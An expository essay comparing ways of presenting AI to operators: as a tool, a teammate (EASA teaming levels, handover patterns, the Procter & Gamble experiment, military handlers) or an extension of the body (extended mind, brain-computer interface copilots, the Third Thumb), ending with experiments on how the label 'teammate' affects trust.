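| Scan the video | Can do it, but misses people in the dark; the operator can make it more reliable | Can do it until she tires; the AI can make it more reliable | A display of the areas where the AI sees poorly |
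| Move the camera closer | Can do it alone | Can do it alone | Notice before the camera moves, and a way to stop it |
| Judge whether a person is a threat | Needs the operator, who knows who lives there | Can do it, but may forget earlier footage; the AI can make it more reliable | A way for the AI to ask and for the operator to tell it what she knows |
| Warn the patrol | Cannot do it, because it has no authority | Can do it alone; the AI can save time by filling in the location | A draft message that the operator can correct |

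The exercise is done to produce the requirements in the last column. Johnson and colleagues sort such requirements under observability, predictability and directability, meaning that each member can see what the other is doing, anticipate it and influence it. The display of dark areas makes the AI more observable, the notice makes it more predictable and the stop control makes it directable.

A simpler method would give each step to whichever party is better at it. The AI would scan and the operator would judge, but the design would make no provision for a person in a dark doorway whom the AI never flagged. The table also shows that both can move the camera, so without a rule they may pull it in different directions. Much of the last column would suit a well-designed tool. The third row fits a tool less well, because the AI has to recognise that it is missing something and start a conversation.

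### A pattern for asking and handing back

van Zoelen, Mioch and colleagues (2023), in *Developing Team Design Patterns for Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, describe a pattern for such cases, which they call "AI Performer and Human Assistant". The name reverses the usual arrangement, since here the person assists the machine. The pattern has four steps:

1. The AI performs a task.
2. While it works, it monitors its own state for anything that needs a person.
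3. When it finds something, it asks for help and passes on the relevant information.
4. The person interprets the situation, makes a decision and hands the task back to the AI.

The pattern is expected to involve people only when the work needs their abilities, leaving them free for other things. Van Zoelen and colleagues recommend it when resources are short and when a person should make some decisions but the AI can carry on with other tasks by itself.

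In one example, a ground robot searches a burning factory where people may still be inside. When it finds a victim, it assesses their condition, for instance with an infrared camera, and decides whether it can handle the situation. If it cannot, as when the victim is conscious and needs someone to talk to, it alerts a firefighter and sends the information it has gathered. The firefighter takes over the conversation and decides what happens next, and the robot can return to its search.

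The pattern depends on the second step. If the robot fails to detect that it can't handle a situation, it won't call for help, and the firefighter, who has turned to other work expecting a call, has no reason to check on it. The pattern therefore suits an AI that can estimate its own uncertainty well. It would be dangerous with the drone detector, which may give no sign that a vehicle is unfamiliar to it. Even when the AI does call, the person who answers hasn't been following the task and has to understand the situation from whatever the AI sent.

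van Zoelen and colleagues derived this pattern and two others from a workshop in Amsterdam in June 2022, where groups of about six people worked through imagined uses of AI. Few of the participants worked in the fields concerned, and nobody had yet evaluated the patterns in a real system. The workshop showed that designers can describe such handovers clearly enough to reuse them, but gave no evidence that crews perform better with them.

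### How Europe's aviation regulator uses the word

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, uses the language of teaming, which the FAA avoids. Its March 2024 guidance calls Level 1 AI "assistance to human" and Level 2 AI "human-AI teaming", and divides Level 2 into two sublevels.

At Level 2A, which EASA calls cooperation, the AI helps the end user accomplish the user's own goal. The AI follows a division of tasks set in advance and reports its decisions and actions to the user. Cooperation does not require the user and the AI to share an awareness of the situation, and communication is not essential to it.

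At EASA's Level 2B, collaboration, the user and the AI work toward a shared goal and solve problems together. They must share situation awareness and be able to change strategy and reassign tasks in real time, which requires communication. EASA adds that an AI really has only a "situation representation" and that the agency uses "situation awareness" for ease of reading.

EASA illustrates Level 2B with an aircraft's descent. The AI controls speed with the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot controls attitude and trim and leaves the throttles alone. EASA calls all the tasks the AI may ever receive the allocation scheme, and the tasks it has at a given moment the allocation pattern. For example, an AI that manages altitude might control only speed during cruise, but also flaps and thrust during the climb. The scheme is fixed at both Level 2A and Level 2B. The pattern follows a plan at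 Level 2A, but can change freely within the scheme at Level 2B.

Only Level 2B is clearly a team by the National Academies' criteria. A Level 2A system that has a fixed job, serves the user's goal and has little need to communicate is close to what Shneiderman would call a supertool, so the American and European regulators disagree less about the machines than their vocabulary suggests. EASA also considers that neither level changes current accountability, so "teaming" does not transfer blame to the AI.

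EASA lets either the human or the AI control a task, but never both at once. This rule prevents conflicts like the one over the camera, but makes it harder for one to back up the other. A pilot who isn't controlling the throttles still has to notice if the speed is wrong, then take the task back before correcting it.

The guidance is not binding, and EASA is still revising it. In June 2026, it released a third version for comment that extends to Level 3, where the human may be far away or absent (EASA, 2026). In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) described Level 2 systems as deciding or acting automatically "under human oversight".

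### Handlers and sidekicks

Some supporters of the teammate framing would choose a metaphor that puts the human in charge. Wood proposes that people who work with opaque military AI should act as its handlers, as soldiers do with combat assault dogs. A dog can be trained and is often very reliable, but nobody can see into its mind and it sometimes disobeys. Wood thinks that an AI whose workings nobody can fully explain calls for the same wariness, and that treating it as a simple tool, like a hammer, would be risky and perhaps negligent.

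Wood bases the argument on familiarity. Dog owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, and tank commanders can feel that something is wrong with a vehicle before they can say what. Wood therefore argues that handlers should be present while engineers train the AI, so that they see the data and the mistakes and try to trick or break the system themselves. A Labrador trained to hunt and one trained to guide a blind person will both fetch a stick, but the hunting dog will charge through obstacles. Wood thinks someone who has watched the training can tell which of the two they have.

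In the field, an officer may order a strike, but the handler decides whether releasing the AI there is lawful and must halt the strike if it is not. The handler is responsible for what the AI then does. Afterwards, the handler helps technicians find out what went wrong and has a say in any retraining. Supporters of the teammate framing can therefore answer the argument from responsibility, because the handler is accountable and has the experience and authority to refuse.

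Wood identifies several ways the comparison with dogs fails. A frightened dog makes one mistake, while a fault in networked software can spread to a whole fleet. Unlike dogs, software is also vulnerable to poisoned training data. Soldiers can also become too attached to their machines. Wood cites reports of a bomb-disposal soldier who tearfully asked a repair shop to put a robot called Scooby-Doo back together, and of another who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot. Risking soldiers' lives to save machines defeats the purpose of using them. Wood suggests pairing the handler with the software and treating each drone or vehicle it runs on as expendable.

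Wood concedes in a footnote that the trust people gain from familiarity with an animal does not always make them better at predicting it, and that some technical knowledge is also necessary. A handler's gut feeling may therefore lead to overtrust, and Wood offers no experiment that compares handlers with ordinary operators. Wood's proposal also assumes that a handler can be present throughout training. This is feasible for a detector that a military laboratory builds for one unit, but less so for a commercial model that a company trains elsewhere and replaces every few months.

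Calling an AI a sidekick also ranks it below the person who makes the decisions, though the image is looser. The role is much like the "aide or helper" that the National Academies committee lists among the possible roles for AI. The committee also quotes Shneiderman, who groups the sidekick with the teammate, the buddy and the assistant, and asks whether designers can deliver on such an image. His doubt applies especially to the sidekick. Sidekicks in fiction are above all loyal, so the label may encourage people to believe that the AI is loyal, which is the belief an AI is least able to justify, whereas a handler expects to need a means of control.

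### The Procter & Gamble experiment

The best-known evidence for AI as a teammate comes from office work. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a field experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. In a one-day online workshop, they developed ideas for products, packaging or marketing that their business units needed. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts who did not know who had used AI scored the quality of the ideas.

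| Working arrangement | Solutions | Quality compared with working alone without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 154 | – |
| Pair, no AI | 115 | +0.24 standard deviations |
| Alone, with AI | 155 | +0.37 |
| Pair, with AI | 126 | +0.39 |

If the scores followed a normal distribution, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations would lift an average solution above roughly 64 per cent of those from people working alone without AI. People with AI did at least as well as pairs without it. The AI also gave them some of the breadth a partner would bring. Without AI, research staff tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but people with AI produced more balanced proposals whatever their background. People with AI also reported more positive emotions.

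However, the experiment varied whether people had access to AI, not how it was framed. No group used the same chatbot described as a "tool", so the results cannot show that calling it a teammate helped. They support the claim that AI is useful in work that people usually do in teams, which Shneiderman could accept without changing his argument. The chatbot also hardly counted as a team member by the stricter criteria, since people prompted it and had received an hour's training in how to do so.

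The figures for pairs are also less favourable than the title suggests. Pairs with AI scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher than pairs without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. They scored hardly higher than individuals with AI, so on this task the AI seems to have replaced much of what a second person contributed. Because the task was to produce a good idea, the quality scores do not measure how often people followed the AI when it was wrong.

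### Learning to work with the AI

If an AI is presented as a team member, training has to cover how to work with it as well as how to operate it. Researchers who study human teams distinguish taskwork, the skills of the job itself, from teamwork, the skills of doing it with others. An operator who has mastered the detector's controls and error rates has learned only the taskwork.

She first needs to know the AI's role and its habits: which sectors it watches, when it speaks up, and what it does when two duties conflict. Some habits will look strange. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* describes agents that learned a spaceship game by trial and error and took to spinning as they flew. The spinning made no sense to people but didn't prevent cooperation, so a partner would have to learn to ignore it. Other odd behaviour may be a sign of failure, and she will probably learn to tell the difference only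 by practising with that particular system.

Communication has to run both ways. The operator should learn the AI's phrases and what it will do after using each one, and should also learn to tell it what it cannot see, such as that a wedding will bring a crowd into the street at six. People are not used to briefing their equipment. Operators also have to guard against picking up a partner's bad habits, since the crews working with the synthetic agent copied its habit of keeping information to itself. The National Academies committee notes that the influence can also be good, since an agent that modelled good coordination subtly coached its crew.

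Handovers need rehearsal because the operator and the AI can each act as if the other has the task. A crew could practise having the AI hand back control of the camera at an awkward moment. The operator would confirm aloud that she has it and repeat back what the AI was tracking. In EASA's terms, she must always know the current allocation pattern, including just after it has changed.

Mutual monitoring means that the operator watches the AI's work while doing her own, and accepts that it watches hers. If it alerts her that she has not looked at the north side for ten minutes, she should treat the alert as useful, even if it irritates her. She also has to decide when to overrule the AI. Wood's handlers would learn this by provoking failures in training and by being suspicious of the AI in any new environment. A crew might agree before the mission on when to overrule it, because overruling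 a partner that is usually right is hard to do in seconds.

### Expecting a colleague

The typical mistake under this framing is to expect human judgement from the AI. A human lookout told to watch for trucks would still mention a house on fire, but an AI trained to recognise vehicles and people may not detect the fire at all. The problem gets worse as the AI gets better at volunteering information. When a good colleague says nothing, there is usually nothing to report, and an operator who thinks of the AI as a colleague may assume the same when the AI is silent about something it cannot interpret.

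People may also expect loyalty. A pilot with an autonomous wingman has to believe that it will "have his back", and designers can easily encourage this belief without changing what the machine can do. In research that *Human–Autonomy Teaming* cites, people who read that a robot's stated intention was to sacrifice itself for others rated it as more benevolent and as having more integrity. The review also reports Lee and See's view that people who credit automation with good intentions are really judging its designers.

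Supporters of the framing disagree about whether to encourage people to see AI as humanlike. The same review argues that people need to attribute some humanness and benevolence to a very autonomous and interdependent machine, or they will waste effort on "continual dysfunctional monitoring and second guessing". The National Academies committee wants the teamwork without the humanlike features. This position is safer where errors could do serious harm, because an operator who stops second-guessing a benevolent-seeming partner also stops catching its mistakes. But it may be hard to maintain, since people readily respond to machines socially even when the designer did not intend it.

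An operator who expects judgement or loyalty from an AI and finds it missing may feel let down in a way she would not by a faulty instrument. Shneiderman predicts that users will be "misled, deceived, and disappointed". The operator is then likely to swing from overtrust to undertrust. If she assumed that the AI was looking out for her and learns that it never detected the danger, she may start ignoring its warnings about trucks, even though those were always reliable. *The Cybernetic Teammate* cites a laboratory study in which teams did worse after an AI joined them, even though it was better than people at the task, because trust fell and coordination failed.

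## The case for presenting AI as part of the human body

A tool and a team member are both separate from the operator, who has to read the AI's output or listen to its reports. Designers who present AI as an extension of the body try to remove that step. In the drone example, the operator feels the belt of motors press on her left side and looks left.

### Two senses of "cyborg"

A device makes someone a cyborg in the bodily sense when it contributes to their movements or senses. Examples include prostheses, exoskeletons, extra robotic limbs, electrical stimulation that moves the wearer's muscles, displays in the field of view, and brain-computer interfaces, which turn recorded brain activity into commands for a machine. Many of these devices contain no AI. Designers add it to interpret a noisy signal or to finish a movement that the person can only begin.

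In the cognitive sense, a person thinks with an AI so closely that it is hard to tell which of them contributed what. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coined "midtended" in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* to describe such work, which falls between what a person directs from within and what outside processes add.

In February 2023, the LessWrong users NicholasKees and janus turned this way of working into a research programme in their post *Cyborgism*. They wanted AI safety researchers to think with language models instead of delegating research to autonomous AI agents, which they considered more dangerous. The person would supply goals and judgement, and the model a wide range of text. In Loom, an interface built for this, the user has the model write several continuations of a passage, picks one, edits it and generates new continuations from there.

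Evidence about one sense may not apply to the other. An experiment with a robotic thumb can show how quickly people learn to move it, but not whether a lawyer will remember which arguments in a brief came from a chatbot. The cognitive sense also overlaps with the team-member framing. *Feeling Guilty Being a c(ai)borg* (Aal, Aal and colleagues, 2025) describes AI both as an extension of human capabilities and as a "collaborative partner". Most people who think with a language model do so by talking to it, an interaction that designers of bodily extensions try to avoid.

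### Why a conversation can get in the way

Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox PARC, criticised the copilot metaphor in a 1992 talk. His example was software that helps a pilot avoid a collision. Software designed as a copilot would call out a warning and tell the pilot which way to turn. Weiser preferred a cockpit that made the pilot aware of nearby aircraft as directly as people are aware of the walls of a room, so the pilot would not need a warning.

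The software researcher Geoffrey Litt makes this argument in *Enough AI copilots! We need AI HUDs* (2025). A HUD, or head-up display, projects flight information onto the pilot's view of the outside world. Litt's everyday example is the spellchecker, which underlines misspelled words in red so that the writer sees the mistakes without discussing them with an assistant. Litt would still delegate routine, predictable work to something like a copilot, but he thinks experts doing difficult work may gain more from an interface that extends their perception.

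The time saved can be substantial when each action is short. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), a philosophy paper, reports David Kirsh and Paul Maglio's measurements of people playing Tetris, a game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in one's head and about 300 on the screen, including 200 to select the button. Players therefore turn shapes on the screen partly to find out whether they fit. Asking an assistant to turn the shape would take much longer than the 700 milliseconds that the button saves.

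Conversation also takes up attention. A drone operator who hears "possible threat, rooftop, left" has to understand the words and work out which rooftop they mean while the video keeps moving. A belt leaves her eyes and ears free, but it has to press at the right moment and on the right side. Alicea (2018) explains in *An Integrative Introduction to Human Augmentation Science* that signals to different senses can interfere with each other unless they coincide in time and place, and cites a flight-simulator study in which cues that matched in location improved recall by 131 per cent.

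The argument is weaker when the AI or the operator has something complicated to communicate. The AI cannot use a belt to explain that the light is poor or ask who lives in a house, and the operator cannot use it to tell the AI about a wedding at six. The extension framing best suits fast work in which the operator can act on a simple signal.

### When a notebook counts as memory

Clark and Chalmers give the framing a philosophical basis. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere. To visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in it and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory.

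Their general principle is that if something outside the head does a job that everyone would call thinking if it happened inside the head, it is part of the person's thinking. It must also be available when the person needs it. It can fail occasionally, since sleep and intoxication also interrupt the brain.

In *Revising Bloom's Taxonomy for Dual-Mode Cognition in Human-AI Systems*, Ayodele, Obayiuwana and colleagues (2026) adapt this idea to AI in education. They propose four conditions under which a person and an AI think as one unit:

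- Reliability: the AI is consistently available, and the person routinely turns to it.
- Integration: its outputs enter the person's reasoning without full independent verification.
- Automatic endorsement: the person generally believes it, as people believe their own memories, and checks it only occasionally.
- Reciprocal adaptation: the person changes how they think to make use of the AI, and their directions shape its output.

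Two of these conditions require the person to check the AI less. That is reasonable if the AI is reliable. People would get little done if they verified every memory, for example. But the conditions describe how the person treats the AI, not how accurate it is, so an unreliable AI could meet all four. Ayodele and colleagues recognise that students may overestimate the AI, so they want students to learn when to trust it and how to notice when its performance declines.

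Philosophers still dispute the extended mind. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that being closely connected to a process does not make something part of it. Clark still defends the idea in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), where he writes that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems" and treats generative AI as the latest in a long series of non-biological resources. Designers do not need to settle the dispute, because a belt can save the operator time whether or not it is part of her mind.

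In *Homo Cyberneticus*, the computer scientist Jun Rekimoto (2019) proposes replacing human-AI interaction with "human-AI integration", in which designers regard AI as part of the person instead of as a separate entity. His example is a system that generates speech from ultrasound images of a person silently mouthing words. Users hear the result and adjust how they move their mouths, much as people learn to speak by listening to themselves.

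### How a device becomes part of oneself

Rekimoto's users are learning through a feedback loop, which is also how incorporation is thought to begin. Incorporation means coming to experience a device as part of one's own body or thinking. A related experience is the sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of an action. A common explanation in psychology, the comparator model, concerns agency, and practice and touch can take the process further:

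1. A person intends a movement, and her brain predicts what she will see and feel.
2. The device moves, and its effect reaches her senses.
3. If the effect matches the prediction in timing and direction, the movement feels like hers.
4. With practice, her predictions improve, and her attention shifts from the controls to the task.
5. If sight and touch also agree about where the device is, it may begin to feel like part of her body.

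In 1998, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen demonstrated the effect of matching sight and touch with the rubber hand illusion. They hid a person's real hand, placed a rubber one in view, and stroked both with paintbrushes. When the strokes were synchronized, people tended to feel the touch where they saw the rubber hand, and some felt that the rubber hand was their own. The illusion was weaker when the strokes were not synchronized.

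People can have a sense of agency over a device without feeling that it is part of their body. Computer users feel that they move the cursor, but few feel that it is part of them. An operator could therefore learn to act through the belt fluently and still experience it as equipment.

Incorporation probably fails when this process is disrupted. A delay separates the effect from the prediction, and even a few hundred milliseconds can weaken the sense of agency. If the same intention has different effects at different times, the person can't learn what to predict. A device that acts independently causes a mismatch between prediction and effect even if it acts correctly. In the workshop paper *Beyond Human*, Li, Withana and colleagues (2025) ask whether an exoskeleton that moves before its wearer intends to move is helping or taking control.

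Designers who want incorporation should therefore keep the device continuously coupled to the person, with very little delay and no dialogue. The same intention or event should always produce the same effect. For the drone belt, pressure would rise and fall with the detector's score for each direction, and the left motor would always mean left. An update that changed what a given pressure meant would force the operator to relearn the signals, even if it made the detector more accurate.

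### An interface that shares control

These requirements are hard to meet when the person's own signal is poor. Electrodes on the scalp can record brain activity without surgery (EEG), but the recordings are noisy. Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) added AI to an EEG interface to compensate for the noise. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) first described it in the preprint *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, and published the study the next year in Nature Machine Intelligence. Although they call the AI a copilot, it is designed as an extension of the user, not a teammate. Users don't talk to it, and it adjusts their movements as they happen.

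The study had four participants, one of whom was paralysed from the waist down. He moved a cursor left or right by attempting to move his left or right leg, up by attempting to move both, and down by staying still. The other three actually moved their hands and feet. A neural network and a statistical filter turned the last second of EEG into a direction and speed, 20 times a second.

The cursor had to reach one of eight targets around a circle, then return to the centre. The copilot received only the cursor's position and the decoded movement, and nobody told it which target the user wanted. It estimated how likely each of the nine locations was, and gave each one a pull on the cursor, modelled on the attraction between electric charges. The sum of these pulls was the copilot's own suggested velocity. The system then combined it with the user's:

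*v* = 0.6*b* + 0.3*c*

Here *b* is the velocity decoded from the brain, *c* is the copilot's velocity, and *v* is the cursor's velocity. If *b* points right and *c* points up at the same speed, the cursor moves right and up, at about 27 degrees above horizontal. If *b* and *c* point in opposite directions at equal speed, the cursor moves in the direction of *b* at 0.3 of that speed. The copilot can reverse the cursor's direction only if *c* opposes *b* and is more than twice as fast. But *b* is itself an estimate of what the user intended, so the cursor may follow *b* and still not move as the user wanted.

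In the preprint, the paralysed participant hit 4.3 times as many targets per minute with the copilot as without it. The published abstract, which Special Education Today quotes, gives 3.9 times. The other participants hit about 2.3 times as many. Most of the improvement came from stopping on the target. The median time between first touching a target and settling on it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05 seconds, while the time to reach it did not fall significantly. The copilot thus helped most with fine control, which scalp recordings support least well.

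Participants also used the interface to steer a robotic arm over a table. A second copilot, with a camera, grasped a block automatically when the arm came within 2.54 centimetres of it and put the block down near a marked cross. Without this copilot, users had to hold the arm roughly still for four seconds to make it attempt a grasp. The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025) includes the number of successful trials when participants moved one specified block to one specified cross:

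| Participant | Successes without the copilot | Successes with the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed participant | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| H1, not paralysed | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| H2, not paralysed | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| H4, not paralysed | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

All four improved, but the paralysed participant still failed in 22 of 32 trials. He did better in a longer task that allowed him to correct mistakes. He had to place four blocks on four crosses in a given order, and 93 per cent of the blocks ended up in the right place. The task took him about six and a half minutes. UCLA Samueli Newsroom's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that he could not do it without AI.

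The results also depend on who took part. The researchers tried the interface for a day with two more people with spinal injuries, but could not decode their attempted leg movements well enough and did not look for other movements that might work. The paralysed participant missed a session because strong phantom pain made his signals unusable.

Better performance also does not establish that anyone incorporated the device. When Lee and colleagues simulated users to train the copilot, they assumed that a change of direction would take 300 to 600 milliseconds to appear in the decoded signal, which is slow for incorporation. They did not report whether participants felt that they or the copilot had moved the cursor. They warn that such systems may reduce users' autonomy and frustrate them.

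More help from the AI can make a device less like a limb. The editorial *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities* describes work by Douglas and colleagues in which users could either control robots directly or set a goal and let the robots work out the movements. Greater autonomy reduced the users' workload without reducing accuracy. But a person who chooses "fetch the cup" and watches a robot do it is delegating, which moves the design towards the team-member framing.

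Another approach is to use a better signal. In *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control*, a man with paralysed limbs used an implanted interface to control three groups of virtual fingers, hitting an average of 76 targets a minute. He then used these finger movements to fly a virtual drone through obstacle courses. The implant picked up much more of the person's own intended movement, but it required brain surgery.

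### Learning to use an extra thumb

The best-known experiment on learning to use an extra body part involves no AI. The Third Thumb, designed by Dani Clode, is a robotic thumb worn beside the little finger and controlled by pressing sensors under the big toes. In *Robotic hand augmentation drives changes in neural body representation* (2021), Paulina Kieliba, Clode, Roni Maimon-Mor and Tamar Makin trained 20 able-bodied people to use it over five days. The participants used the thumb in the laboratory and at home, wearing it for two to six hours a day. Ten others wore a version that did not move.

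Those who trained became better at picking up several objects with one hand and at other tasks that normally take two hands. They could build a tower of blocks with the thumb while doing arithmetic or wearing a blindfold, so they no longer had to give it their full attention or watch it. They also reported a stronger feeling that the thumb was part of their body.

Training also affected the natural hand. People moved their fingers in less typical combinations while using the thumb, and brain scans showed that the activity patterns for individual fingers had become slightly less distinct, even with the thumb off. When the researchers scanned some participants again a week later, this change had subsided.

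Clode, Makin and colleagues (2024) later tested 596 visitors to a science exhibition, aged 3 to 96. About 98 per cent could move objects with the thumb within their first minute of using it. Basic control therefore comes quickly, and the five days of training were needed for fluency.

These results support the extension framing, but the thumb is an easy case because it moves only when the wearer presses a toe, and the same press always has the same effect. It does not try to predict what the wearer wants, so the experiments cannot show whether people would also incorporate a thumb that sometimes grasped a cup by itself. More complicated devices can take much longer to learn. The review *Assistive Technologies for Individuals with a Disability from a Neurological Condition* describes a patient with paralysed limbs who trained for 13 weeks with an implanted interface before making skilful,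 coordinated movements with a prosthetic arm.

### What practice has to include

To learn to use an extension, an operator needs hours or days of practice with immediate feedback, on the device she will actually use. A manual cannot replace this practice. For example, she might wear the drone belt while scanning footage of familiar streets until she turns towards the pressure without translating it into words.

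Practice may not help much if the machine does most of the adapting. The participants in the UCLA study controlled the cursor without the copilot in five sessions over 9 to 36 days. Their performance stayed stable, but a measure combining speed, accuracy and target size did not improve significantly. Meanwhile, the decoder was repeatedly adjusted to their changing brain signals. These adjustments keep the device usable but give users less reason to learn.

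The operator also has to notice when the device is acting instead of her. Clark and Chalmers quote a novel by Maureen McHugh in which a man connected to a computer system wonders "how do I know what is system and what is Zhang?" The UCLA researchers told participants before each arm trial whether the copilot was on, so their results do not show whether people could feel the difference. A trainer could test this by secretly varying how much the AI contributes and asking the operator whether she or the AI made each movement.

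Noticing how much the AI contributed is at least as important in cognitive work. Ayodele and colleagues want students to recognise when their apparent understanding is "borrowed from AI without genuine comprehension". Students can check this by closing the chatbot and explaining the argument to somebody else.

Finally, operators need to practise with the device switched off, because some effects of training can persist after people take a device off, as the brain scans in the thumb study showed. Alicea makes a similar point about prism glasses, which shift what the wearer sees. People adapt to the glasses, then experience after-effects when they remove them. A drone operator who has worn the belt for a month might scan less carefully without it because she is still waiting to feel its pressure.

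The philosopher Sven Nyholm (2023) takes seriously both the hope that AI will extend people's minds and the fear that relying on it will leave them fewer chances to train their own intelligence. As an example of the fear, a commenter on the LessWrong post *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* described watching young programmers rely on an AI model to write code and then get stuck when it could not fix its own bugs. This is only an anecdote, but it describes people who seemed competent until the AI could not solve a problem for them.

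### Errors that feel like one's own

The framing's main advantage also leads to its most serious predicted failure. An operator who uses a device without thinking about it may also follow its errors without thinking about them. Clark and Chalmers imagine a second Otto, who once mistakenly wrote in his notebook that the museum was on 51st Street. They use him to argue about what makes up a belief, but he also illustrates this failure, because he treats the entry as a memory and walks confidently to the wrong street.

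The drone operator could go wrong in the same way. If the belt presses on her left, she may feel that she noticed something there herself, and give a false alarm about a harmless truck the extra trust that people give their own perceptions. Missed threats are harder to catch, because when the detector fails to recognise a person in a dark doorway, the belt stays still and the street feels empty. A tool at least displays "no threat", which the operator can question. Whether people check a merged AI less is a separate empirical question.

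The opposite failure is that the operator rejects the device. If it lags, moves unexpectedly or changes its mapping, she may experience it as foreign and stop using it, even when it would improve her results. The same can happen with language models. One writer in the study by Aal and colleagues felt uneasy when standardised AI responses overshadowed his "nuanced but imperfect writing style". Another remained deeply uncomfortable using AI for everyday or professional tasks. Their unease may have protected them from accepting text they did not mean, but it could equally lead someone to discard good suggestions.

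Engineers have tried to let users reject individual actions without rejecting the whole device. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes a robot that plans its own path around obstacles while an EEG system monitors the user for error-related potentials, brain signals that occur when a person perceives a mistake. If the user dislikes the path, this signal acts as a veto, and the robot can learn the user's preference from three to five demonstrations. The system detected these signals with about 70 per cent accuracy, too low to rely on for safety. Even a perfect detector would help only when the user perceived the mistake, which is least likely when the machine's movement feels like their own.

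## Does the label alone change trust?

An organisation can start calling its AI a "teammate" without changing the software. Most arguments for the team-member framing concern how a system is built, for example whether it reports without being prompted or asks for help when it cannot finish a task. Researchers can test the label separately by randomly assigning people to hear different descriptions of the same AI. If trust then differs between the groups by more than chance would explain, the description caused the difference.

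### Why one word might matter

Small signs of membership can change how people treat each other. *What's in a Name?* (2026), by Alexandra Harris-Watson, Changyoon Byun and Lindsay Larson, cites a 2005 study by Kane and colleagues on newcomers to human teams. People were more likely to accept ideas from a newcomer who shared their group identity, even if the only signs of it were a group name or matching pens and nametags.

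Harris-Watson and her co-authors expected the word "teammate" to affect people's view of AI through mind perception, which means attributing mental states to something. They divide it into agency (planning and pursuing goals) and conscious experience (feelings and sensations). Mind perception is separate from judging quality, since people can find a grammar checker very reliable without believing that it wants anything. Researchers who write about AI teammates often assume that a teammate has its own aims, so the label may lead other people to assume this too. An operator who is told that the drone detector is her teammate might suppose that it decides for itself where to look.

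Earlier experiments gave this idea some support. In a 2014 study by Waytz and colleagues, presenting a self-driving car as more autonomous and humanlike affected how much people trusted it. *Two Many Cooks* (2021) mentions research that linked the teammate framing to how people communicated with an autonomous agent.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work on metaphors and primed beliefs. People tend to attribute humanlike minds to technology, and do so more when someone simply describes a system as if it were a person. However, most of this work used imaginary systems or chatbots built for the experiment, and people who already use a language model every day may be harder to influence.

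### Two opposing effects of "teammate"

Harris-Watson and colleagues first studied role perception, which is what people take the AI to be. They surveyed 751 US employees who used AI at work at least weekly. Each employee thought of one AI system and rated how much they saw it as a tool, a support and a teammate.

Employees who saw the AI as a teammate attributed more agency and conscious experience to it, and these links were stronger than those for seeing it as a tool. Those who attributed more agency to the AI also found it more useful and easier to use, and had more cognitive trust in it. Affective trust was linked to attributed conscious experience rather than agency. But the survey cannot establish cause, because finding an AI useful may lead someone to see it as a teammate.

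The researchers then tested role presentation, meaning what people are told about a role, using vignettes, which are short written scenes that participants imagine themselves in. In one experiment, 485 students read that a newcomer was joining their team. The newcomer was either a person or an AI, and the text called it either a "teammate" or a "support". The researchers chose "support" because people do not usually call a human colleague a tool.

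On a seven-point scale, students rated the AI's agency at 4.68 when it was called a "teammate" and 4.35 when it was called a "support", a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .062). The label had no significant effect on the AI's perceived conscious experience. It also made no difference to ratings of human newcomers, whose agency averaged 5.87. People are probably less sure what an AI can do than what a person can do, so a label could affect their ratings of an AI more.

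The other experiment, with 505 students, compared the labels "teammate" and "tool" for an AI joining a team. This time, "teammate" raised both the AI's perceived agency and its perceived conscious experience. The students also rated how useful the AI would be, how easy it would be to interact with, and whether they intended to interact with it.

Harris-Watson and colleagues used path analysis to split the label's effect into parts. Leaving out conscious experience, which their model also included, the calculation for usefulness looks like this:

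agency = constant + *a* × label

usefulness = constant + *b* × agency + *c* × label

The label counts as 0 for "tool" and 1 for "teammate". The number *a* is how much the word "teammate" raises perceived agency, and *b* is how much the usefulness rating rises with each point of agency. Multiplying them gives the effect of the label that runs through agency. The direct effect, *c*, is the difference between students who read different labels but attributed the same agency to the AI. The results were:

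| Outcome | Effect through agency | Direct effect | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | +0.10 | −0.27 | −0.17 |
| Ease of interaction | +0.09 | −0.42 | −0.33 |
| Intention to interact | +0.13 | −0.35 | −0.22 |

Calling the AI a teammate made students see it as more capable of acting for itself, and students who saw it that way tended to rate it as more useful. But among students who thought it equally capable of acting for itself, those who read "teammate" found it less useful than those who read "tool".

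Comparing the averages of the two groups would show only the sum of the label's direct effect and its effect through agency. For usefulness, that sum is about −0.17, which is hard to distinguish from zero because the direct effect alone has a standard error of 0.11. The label had no significant correlation with two of the three outcomes until the researchers accounted for mind perception. If the effect through agency had been +0.27 instead of +0.10, it would have cancelled the direct effect exactly, and someone who compared only the averages would have concluded that the label did nothing.

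Something other than mind perception must explain the direct effect. Harris-Watson and colleagues suggest that the word "teammate" may make people feel their jobs are threatened. In Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?* (2026), Harris-Watson reports that ordinary people usually react negatively to the idea of AI teammates, which leads them to think about job security and whether they are being devalued as workers.

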